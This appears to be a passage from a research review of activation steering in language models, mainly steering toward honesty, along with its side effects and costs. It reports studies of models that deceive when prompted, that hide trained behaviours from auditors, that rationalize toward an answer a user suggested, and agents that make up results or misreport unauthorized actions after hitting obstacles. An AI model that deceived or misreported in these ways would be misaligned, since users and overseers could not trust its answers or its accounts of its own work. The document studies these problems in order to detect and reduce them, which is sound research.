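They wrote 50 training scenarios. Each gives the model a role and a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and then a user asks about it. The model answers under two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers average the activations over each answer and train a logistic regression to separate the two groups:

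P(honest) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w and b are the parameters the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. The honesty direction v̂ is w rescaled to length one. For any token, the projection ρ = h·v̂ measures how far its activation lies along this direction. The value of ρ at which the probe assigns equal probability to honesty and dishonesty is m.

In Llama 3.3 70B, this direction is close to the ordinary difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. The probe is more practical because it also supplies the boundary m.

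### Three ways to use the direction

The uniform method adds the same vector to every token. With α = 1, the vector's length equals the gap between the average honest and dishonest projections.

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) changes a token only if ρ < m, and then moves it to a fixed target s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂, with s = (honest mean) + α × (honest standard deviation)

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also leaves a token alone unless ρ < m. It moves the token across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far below it the token was:

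h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose the average projection is 6 for honest answers and 2 for dishonest ones, with the boundary at 4. The table shows how each method affects three tokens, with α = 1 for the uniform method and StMP, and α = 0 for StTP.

| Projection before | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 3.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The methods differ most on the middle token, which is only slightly below the boundary. StTP moves it all the way to the target, while StMP barely changes it.

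For Llama, Herbster and colleagues used much stronger settings, with α = 4 for the uniform method and StMP and α = 36 for StTP. This put StTP's target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean, far beyond the average of any honest answer in the training set.

### Honesty gained and ability lost

The researchers tested the methods on 112 new scenarios of the same kind. A language model, given what each answer should disclose, scored honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 93 when prompted to be honest and 24 when prompted to deceive. The table shows how much steering raised the score under the deceptive prompt, along with two measures of general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which compares steered and unsteered answers to everyday requests, so 50 percent means no loss in quality.

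| Method | Honesty under a deceptive prompt | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 50% |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | about 9% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | about 9% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | about 42% |

StTP does badly on ordinary tasks in Llama because many neutral tokens fall near or below the honesty boundary, like the middle token in the example. StTP preserved general ability in a second model, Qwen3.6 27B. StMP did the least damage in Llama but also produced the smallest gain in honesty. The table doesn't show whether a weaker uniform vector that raised honesty only to 62 would do more damage than StMP.

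The same direction also worked in situations unlike the training scenarios. On MASK, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with StTP, 77.1 percent with uniform steering and 75.5 percent with StMP. If evasive replies count toward the score, as they usually do on MASK, some of this gain could come from evasion.

Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors have to lie to the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with StTP and to 80 percent with StMP. The researchers left out uniform steering so they could attribute the change to honesty instead of poorer play. But by their measurements, StTP damaged Llama's general ability about as much as uniform steering did, so the StMP result is better evidence that honesty caused the change.

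AuditBench consists of models trained to have a hidden behavior and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator tries to discover the behavior. With StTP or StMP as one of its tools, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering and 35 to 39 percent with the benchmark's original honesty vector. The original tool adds its vector at every token, at layer 40 (*AuditBench*, 2026). StTP and StMP steer only selected tokens, but they also used different training examples and an earlier layer (26), so token selection may explain only part of the improvement.

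The last test used a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering with the direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4 percent with StTP and 74.6 percent with StMP. Steering evidently made the model more honest, but it was less effective against the broader misbehavior. The fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, and steering lowered it only to 24.2 percent with StTP and 20.8 percent with StMP.

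### Steering the prompt as well as the answer

In these tests, the researchers steered the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. The results differed greatly when they steered only the answer. The table gives honesty scores under the deceptive prompt. Without steering, Llama scored 24 and Qwen scored 31.

| Method | Llama, prompt and answer | Llama, answer only | Qwen, prompt and answer | Qwen, answer only |
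|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | 38 | 80 | 45 |
| StTP | 77 | 42 | 66 | 47 |
| StMP | 62 | 42 | 54 | 39 |

With uniform steering in Llama, for example, steering the answer alone achieved

(38 − 24) / (75 − 24) = 14 / 51 ≈ 27 percent

of the full gain. Changing what the model computes before it starts to answer therefore matters a great deal. One explanation is that the model prepares a deceptive answer while it reads the prompt, and that steering changes this preparation. Herbster and colleagues suggest a simpler one, which is that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the malicious instruction. The model might then behave much as if nobody had told it to deflect. This resembles the doubt about steering at the last word of a line of verse, which may change what the model remembers instead of what it plans.

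Steering only the prompt, and then only its last token, would help separate these explanations. If steering the last token alone produced most of the gain, that gain would have occurred with the instruction intact and still available to later tokens.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

A model may also mislead without being told to, by writing reasoning that leads to an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study as the planned rhymes. They asked the model for a calculation that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4.

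Haiku can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.76. The researchers traced the "8" in 0.8 back through the model's features and found that Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer to an intermediate result that would produce it. Features for the suggested "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8.

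The researchers tested this account by suppressing features in the model. Suppressing features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing features that represent the result of the division, or that promote the digit 8, made the model less likely to begin its response with "8". When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku correctly computed the square root of 64 as 8 regardless of the answer the user suggested.

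This fits the definition of backward planning, although the target came from the prompt, so the model only had to retrieve it.

The answer 0.8 may also not be a lie in MASK's sense, because Haiku probably had no belief about the cosine for it to contradict. Haiku still misled the user by presenting the number as the result of a calculation. Without a suggested answer, it misled the user by claiming to have used a calculator when it had apparently just guessed.

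The interventions, including suppressing the "4", changed the number but didn't get the model to give the honest answer, which was that it couldn't compute the cosine. To get the honest answer, a researcher would probably have to change the model's decision to use the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace that decision because it depends on attention, which their method takes as given. They also chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find.

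Two other studies suggest that models other than Haiku also reason toward an answer they already have. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes that predict, before the model writes its first word, whether it will rationalize an answer suggested in the prompt. However, probes alone aren't enough to locate a plan that a steering vector could change.

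### Intervening before the lie

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) come closest to testing honesty steering at a sentence boundary. They put reasoning models in situations where deception would help them but no prompt asked for it, such as selling a car with hidden defects. At the ends of selected sentences in the written reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If one sentence raised this rate by more than 30 percentage points, they classified it as a commitment to deceive.

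Depending on the model, only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive examples contained such a sentence. In the rest, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start. When there was a commitment, it came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning, so steering only at the start of the reasoning might be too early.

Merrill and Srivastava then steered a small set of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model toward honesty for 50 tokens, starting just before the model committed to deceiving. Deception fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent on average. The researchers point out that the model can commit to deceiving again once the steering stops. Fifty tokens cover two or three sentences of this model's reasoning, so the experiment tested steering over a short stretch of text rather than at a single boundary. It also didn't test 50 tokens of steering that started elsewhere,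 so it doesn't show whether the starting point matters.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of a brief push toward honesty could last. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes an experiment that made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning. Deceptive answers lasted for fewer sentences in a row than honest ones and changed to honest ones more often than the reverse. If deception is the less stable state, a small change may be enough to end it, though Merrill and Srivastava's modest result suggests that it often isn't.

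Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, intervened earlier, in agents that carry out multi-step tasks. When the agents ran into an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, they either reported the problem or made something up. A detector could usually predict which from the model's activations. Even without the last seven steps before the outcome became visible, it scored a deceptive run higher than an honest one about 90 percent of the time. Similar detectors did no better than chance after only the first step of a task, so the agents don't seem to start with a detectable intention to deceive.

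When the detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues steered the model toward honesty for the rest of the run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56 percent) became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The steering began before the lie and continued through the text that contained it, so the result doesn't show that the steering before the lie was responsible.

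Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that the most reliable way to stop agents from misreporting their unauthorized actions was to prevent those actions.

No published experiment appears to have compared applying an honesty vector at discourse boundaries, or at the last token before an answer, with applying it at the same number of other tokens. Herbster and colleagues showed that steering many tokens can make answers more honest, and the cosine example shows that a model can shape its reasoning around a chosen conclusion. Nobody has yet made a model answer honestly by changing such a conclusion early.

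### Sounding candid and being honest

A vector could make a model sound candid without making it honest. For example, the model might write "to be completely transparent" and then repeat the same falsehood. The measures that Herbster and colleagues used mostly guard against this, so candid phrasing alone would not have produced the gains. Their judge checked answers against a list of what the model should disclose, MASK compares the facts stated, and the AuditBench investigator had to identify the real hidden behavior.

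The vector seems to affect how the model uses what it knows. The MASK result, too, is hard to explain as a preference for particular words, because the honest answer differs from question to question.

However, the MASK comparison depends on how the researchers measure beliefs. Strong steering can also change a model's answers to neutral questions, as the drop in MMLU scores shows. If they measured beliefs with steering on, a model could score as honest because steering changed its belief to match its statement. Measuring beliefs in the unsteered model avoids this problem.

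Another reason for caution is that the honesty vector described in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) moved a model's activations only partway from those typical of lies to those typical of true answers. It also moved them in other directions, which could make answers less coherent or less relevant.

In all 50 training scenarios, the model has made a mistake and the honest answer is to admit it, so the direction may partly represent admitting fault. The gains on MASK, where many questions concern ordinary facts, suggest it represents more than that. To test this directly, researchers could give the model a record with no errors, have a user accuse it of one, and steer it toward honesty. If steering only makes the model sound candid, it might confess to the error instead of honestly denying it.

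## Side effects of steering and the cases where it fails

A steered answer can show the intended behavior and still be worse than the unsteered answer. Researchers usually check for this with one overall measure, such as perplexity or an exam score. Such a measure can detect garbled text, but it can miss a fluent answer that no longer gives reasons or that contradicts itself.

### Fifteen dimensions of discourse

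Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, compared steered and unsteered answers to 8,284 questions from 11 datasets, each covering one behavior. Each question offers two answers that reflect opposite behaviors, such as taking a small reward now or waiting for a larger one. The researchers built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then steered each model toward and away from each behavior at four strengths.

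A language model acting as judge compared 288 pairs of answers and named the ways they differed, without a list of changes chosen in advance. This produced 1,028 overlapping labels, which one person merged into 26 dimensions, such as formality and reasoning depth. The judge then scored every answer on each dimension as 0 (absent), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong).

To check the judge's scores, a person also scored 120 of the pairs. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the two agreed on the direction of each change. They kept 12 dimensions with a kappa of at least 0.41, a common threshold for moderate agreement. The average kappa for these was 0.48. They also kept ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, which were too rare for kappa to be reliable, because another measure put agreement at about 0.9. That figure is weaker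 evidence than it appears, because two raters can agree most of the time by scoring nearly everything 0 when a trait is missing from more than 85 percent of pairs.

The 11 discarded dimensions included the one most closely related to a text's plan, which measured how much the order of the text conveys emphasis. Its kappa was only 0.20, so the study provides no reliable evidence on whether steering reorganizes a text.

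### What changed

Across three models, 11 datasets and 15 dimensions, steering caused a statistically significant shift in 424 of 495 comparisons (86 percent). Most comparisons covered hundreds of questions, enough for even a small shift to be significant, so this percentage doesn't indicate how large the shifts were.

Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94 percent of the comparisons, more contradictory in 91 percent, more metaphorical in 76 percent and more repetitive in 61 percent. They were less formal in 46 percent and more formal in 30 percent. They offered less evidence for their claims in 49 percent and more in 33 percent. Other changes depended on the model. For example, reasoning became deeper in Qwen but shallower in Llama and Gemma.

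Each comparison pools answers steered toward a behavior with answers steered away from it, so a vector's opposite effects, such as making answers more formal in one direction and less formal in the other, would partly cancel. Damage that occurs in both directions would not, which may be why the results for ambiguity and contradiction are so consistent. When asked whether it would deceive users, steered Llama accepted the request with "I'm happy to help with that", then seemed to refuse it with "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case".

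Some shifts may result from the intended change of answer. Without steering, Qwen rejected a statement that AI will bring only benefits and listed several risks, but with steering it agreed and gave no reasons. Disagreeing probably calls for more explanation than agreeing, so the change of answer may account for some of the lost reasoning. Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones that take the same side would test this, and adding random vectors would provide a baseline, but the study did neither.

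Measuring perplexity would not have revealed most of these shifts, because its correlation with the scores never exceeded 0.38 for any dimension in any model. In one example, a user asked Gemma whether it could find out how often a number had appeared on winning lottery tickets. The answers with and without steering were both fluent and both said no, but the steered one was less helpful because it didn't suggest where the user could look.

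### A second vector to undo the damage

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to reverse individual shifts with a second vector. For formality, for example, they averaged the activations at the last token of unsteered answers that scored 2 and subtracted the average for those that scored 0. If v_b is the vector for the intended behavior and v_d is the one for the affected dimension, the corrected activation is

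h' = h + αv_b + sβv_d, with β = k|α|

Here s is 1 when the correction restores a quality that steering removed, and −1 when it removes a quality that steering added. Because β is proportional to the steering strength, the correction is zero when steering is off.

In the two-number example used earlier to explain steering, adding the cheerfulness vector (3, 1) with α = 0.5 changed an activation from (2, 5) to (3.5, 5.5). Suppose the right-hand number tracks formality, so the text is now slightly too formal, and the formality vector is (1, 2). With s = −1 and k = 0.5, β is 0.25 and the correction gives

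(3.5, 5.5) − 0.25 × (1, 2) = (3.25, 5)

Formality returns to 5, but the text also loses some cheerfulness because the two vectors overlap. To avoid this, one variant uses only the part of the formality vector that is at right angles to the cheerfulness vector:

(1, 2) − 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

Another variant adds the second vector at a different layer. All three versions worked about equally well.

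The researchers tested six dimensions, using only answers that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other. They increased k until the score returned to its unsteered value. With the best variant for each case, this worked for about 78 percent of 11,833 answers. In about 93 percent of these successes, the model's preference between the two options did not flip. Both conditions therefore held for roughly

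0.78 × 0.93 ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent of the answers. It was easier to remove an unwanted quality than to restore a lost one. For reasoning depth, removal worked in 96 percent of cases and restoration in 63 percent. Repetition was the hardest to correct, with a success rate of 48 percent. A person who read 484 of the corrected answers found no defects in 74 percent, and the most common defect was repetition.

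The test conditions were more favorable than ordinary use, where one would have to generate and score an unsteered answer to know whether a correction was needed and how strong to make it. The measure of preserved behavior also records only which option the model prefers, so it can miss a change in the answer's argument. When asked whether it would accept a ten-dollar bill to end an argument over it, steered Qwen said yes without giving a reason. The corrected answer also said yes and gave a reason, but it added that involving the authorities or a mediator would be better, which moved the text partway back to the unsteered answer.

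Adarsh and colleagues steered at every generated token, so boundary steering remains untested on these dimensions. It might cause less repetition but more contradictions. For instance, a vector applied at the start of an answer could make the model accept a request, and the model could then refuse it once the steering stops.

### Prompting as the standard to beat

These side effects matter more if another method can produce the same behavior with less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including activation steering, prompting and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model express an assigned concept while it answered everyday requests. A judge rated the expression of the concept from 0 to 2. To measure side effects, the researchers averaged eleven scores covering qualities such as fluency, mathematical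 ability, social bias and truthfulness.

In both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused larger average side effects. The prompts were short instructions that another language model had written for each concept.

Some steering methods did make the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did. One was a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers at all layers and learns how strongly to steer each token. The table compares its results for Gemma 2 2B with those for prompting and the ordinary difference of means. The values are changes on the scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

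| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The poor result for the difference of means matters because most experiments on boundary steering build their vectors this way. However, Yang and colleagues tested it at one layer throughout and with a single strength for all concepts, whereas researchers who study one behavior usually tune both. The ranking could also change for someone who cares about only a few of the eleven scores. None of the 23 methods selects tokens by discourse boundary.

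The results for other languages show that a test on familiar inputs can underestimate side effects. For most methods, the concepts appeared about as strongly as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison reduced the output's relevance more than they did in English.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the assigned concept. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on the vector's direction. This suggests that some side effects follow from what the vector represents and might be predictable.

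### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model toward one behavior affects its other behaviors. They defined 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and initiative, and could reliably steer 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They then scored the steered answers on all 67.

Steering toward one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the effects. Length explains at most 19 percent of the significant effects, so the trade-off involves more than length.

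A common way to predict side effects is to compare steering vectors, on the assumption that adding one will also strengthen any behavior whose vector points in a similar direction. In these models, similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One problem is that two behaviors can affect each other differently, which a single similarity score can't capture. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

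Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j in two steps. They estimate how the steering vector v_i will have changed by the time it reaches a layer four or five layers later, then apply a probe r_j that detects behavior j there:

predicted effect = r_j · (Wv_i)

The matrix W describes how activations change between the two layers. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe for formality is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, which suggests that steering won't affect formality. But if W maps the steering vector to (0.8, 0.4), the dot product becomes 0.4, so we would predict more formal text.

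The researchers learned W and the probes from about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring the effects directly took about 128,000 generations per model. Among the 10 percent of side effects it ranked as largest, the method predicted the direction correctly 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less useful for predicting which effects would be largest, and ranking behaviors by how much they usually change under steering did better.

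Such forecasts could help researchers choose which side effects to test for, but they can't replace the tests. Ong and colleagues steered at every token of the prompt and answer, so their forecasts may not apply to boundary steering, where the effect has to reach later tokens through attention.

Steering a model toward a harmless goal can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced this side effect by replacing part of one layer with a substitute trained to preserve refusals.

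### Why one vector can help and hurt

Steering can have the intended effect on one input and the opposite effect on another. Braun (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions to find out why, in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The thesis includes some of the research behind the shorter paper on reversals discussed earlier.

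For each question, Braun took the activation for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted the activation for the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it fits a question better when that question's difference points in the same direction as the average.

Suppose two questions give the differences (4, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the first difference but −0.32 with the second. Adding the average therefore moves the second question's activation away from the behavior, as measured by its own pair of answers. If the differences were (2, 1) and (1, 2) instead, their average, (1.5, 1.5), would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both.

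Braun found that behaviors whose differences agreed more closely with their average were easier to steer, with larger effects and fewer reversals. More examples would probably not make the other behaviors much easier to steer, because for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The average can be precise and still fit many individual questions badly. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Seven kinds of prompts gave vectors that had different directions but steered about equally well, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard with the others.

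Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answers were well separated along the steering vector. Braun measured separation as

d' = (distance between the two means) / (typical spread within each group)

If the means are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same means but a standard deviation of 4, d' is 1 and they overlap heavily.

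Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of correlations from one layer of one model. Some reversals may instead come from a model's preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which partly explained the unreliable results in earlier work that Braun cites.

If Braun is right, adding a vector at better-chosen tokens can't fully solve the problem, because the vector may still point the wrong way for a given input. Choosing more consistent examples may help more. This might explain why Zhuang and colleagues got a better vector for steering reasoning when they used only stable breaks.

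### Traits and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviors in open-ended answers by steering Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the target behavior. The table compares steering with prompting the same model.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
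| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to write as a particular person. Similarly, activations copied from a paragraph break often contained the next paragraph's general subject but few of its details. However, Bas and Novak steered all 50 behaviors at the same layer, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

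Steering also reduced the average relevance score to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages may include steering strengths that no one would choose in practice. As the strength increased, the target behavior became stronger at first and then weaker, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

Bas and Novak, unlike Braun, found no link between separation and success, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviors. The studies may not conflict, because Bas and Novak did not divide the distance between the two groups by the spread within them. By their measure, the two cases in the d' example would be equally well separated. It is also unclear what they compared, because their paper describes the separation as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another.

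### When the model corrects itself

A steered model sometimes breaks off an answer that has gone wrong and starts again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. A judge looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt out of 100. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30.

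In one example, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B toward body positions while it was explaining probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1 percent of answers contained a successful restart. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers in a control experiment contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. The larger model's higher rate could be due to its size, architecture or training.

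Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect the steering vector itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the unsteered model continue from them as if they were its own. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50 percent of the steered model's, so continued steering makes the correction less likely to work.

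The model stays on topic after a restart while the researchers are still steering it, which is harder to explain. The relevant sentences it has just written might keep it on topic. To test this, the researchers scored the relevance of steered text under three conditions, using 447 answers with successful restarts.

| Starting point for the steered text | Relevance |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
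| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic text was as long as the model's own correction. It accounted for

(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) = 21.7 / 45.8 ≈ 47 percent

of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may be especially effective, or that correcting itself may activate other processes in the model. The way they selected the answers may also explain part of the gap. They define the phenomenon as a restart that improves the answer, so the last row would leave out failed corrections. No similar selection applied to the second row.

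Twenty-six features differed in activity between answers that matched their prompts and answers that did not. Setting these features to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, whereas setting random features to zero did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts happen without them.

When the researchers told the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7 percent of answers and improved in 14.8 percent. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same.

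### Monitoring in writers and models

The model's restarts resemble the reviewing and repair that Flower and Hayes describe in writers. The text has left the topic, but the prompt still states the task, and the model returns to it. In both cases, reading the existing text can be enough to trigger the repair. But this similarity doesn't show that the model has a separate process for monitoring its writing. It may just have learned that an obvious mistake is often followed by a phrase such as "wait" and a better answer.

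The control with off-topic openings suggests that boundary steering may fail when the steered text conflicts with the prompt. Once the vector is removed, the unsteered model continues from the steered text, much as it continued from the off-topic openings. It may then correct itself more often and more successfully than it would under token-level steering. The model should be less likely to correct a gloomier tone when the prompt leaves the tone open, because the tone then doesn't conflict with the prompt.

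A model might also return to its original course gradually, without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these gradual recoveries with a broader judge, but they did not use it for their results because it gave its top-scoring examples an average of 8.2, while human raters gave the same examples 3.3. In a test of boundary steering, researchers could score each sentence after the steered token, which would reveal both explicit and gradual recoveries.

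## Steering compared with prompts, written outlines and retraining

The side effects of steering might be worth accepting if the alternatives took much more work. Researchers often call steering lightweight, and it usually is compared with retraining, but prompting takes even less work because it requires no examples, access to activations or search for the right layer.

### What each method costs

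The table lists the main drawbacks of each method. Retraining usually means fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small set of examples.

| Cost | Prompt | Written outline | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | None | None | Often 50 to 150 contrasting pairs | Dozens to many thousands |
| Computation at setup | None | Writing the outline | Reading the examples, then testing layers and strengths | Training, often with several trial runs |
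| Computation in use | Reading the instruction | Reading the outline | Very little in principle | Usually none |
| Access | Text | Text | Activations | Weights, or a company's training service |
| Work after a model update | Retest | Retest | Recompute and retune | Train again |

Examples are now cheap because another language model can write them. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) paid less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent for the 144 examples for a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with single neurons, which required no examples. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and these vectors steered about as well as trained ones. A person or an AI agent still has to choose the neuron.

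To compare setup costs, suppose a developer wants an open model with 8 billion parameters to write more cheerfully. The developer rents an H200, a high-end graphics processor, for $4 an hour. It reads 25,000 tokens per second and writes 1,000. The steering vector comes from 100 pairs of texts, each text 200 tokens long. The developer tries five layers and 14 strengths, and the model writes ten answers of 128 tokens for each combination. The costs in time are

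reading the examples: 200 × 200 / 25,000 = 1.6 seconds

testing the settings: 5 × 14 × 10 × 128 / 1,000 = 89.6 seconds

Setting up steering takes about 91 seconds in total, which costs 10 cents. A 30-minute fine-tuning run on the same processor would cost $2. Each run took about that long in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Steering is about 20 times cheaper to set up, but it saves only $1.90.

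Nearly all of the cost of steering comes from testing settings, and boundary steering adds another setting, where to add the vector. Trying four schedules would raise the total to about six minutes, or 40 cents, and leave 2,800 answers to score. Fine-tuning also has settings to test, and five trial runs would cost $10. In either case, an hour of the developer's time probably costs more than the computing.

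Steering may also slow the model down. Adding a vector requires only a few thousand additions, compared with roughly 16 billion operations to produce a token in a model of this size. Yet in the experiments by Belitsky and colleagues, ordinary activation steering made each token take about 50 percent longer. In this example, that would add 0.0005 seconds per token, and fine-tuning would become the cheaper option after

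(1,800 − 91) / 0.0005 ≈ 3.4 million tokens

or about 6,800 answers of 500 tokens. Better software could avoid most of this delay, though boundary steering can't use the shortcut of storing the vector as a bias.

The model processes a 50-token instruction in 0.002 seconds. Setting up the steering vector takes as long as processing that instruction about 46,000 times.

When a new model replaces the old one, the developer can reuse the prompt immediately, though it may work differently. The developer usually has to recompute a steering vector, because the new model may represent the behavior in a different direction or at a different layer. Developers also have to repeat fine-tuning, but they can reuse the data and method. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

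### A benchmark of 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they had 72 answers that included it and 72 ordinary answers. The models then had to include the concept in their answers to everyday instructions.

A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

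3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. An answer that just repeats "bridge" when someone has asked for a recipe therefore scores zero. For each steering method and concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths, then scored the method on five others. The table shows results averaged over the two layers.

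| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied with the best fine-tuning method in the smaller model and clearly beat it in the larger one, which probably follows instructions better. The researchers tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because they had limited resources.

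The difference of means was one of the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was poor at steering. As in other cases, information was easier to read from a model than to use for control. The poor steering may be partly because Wu and colleagues built the vectors by averaging over whole texts that didn't include the request for the concept. Ye and colleagues later found that averages over answers alone make weak vectors.

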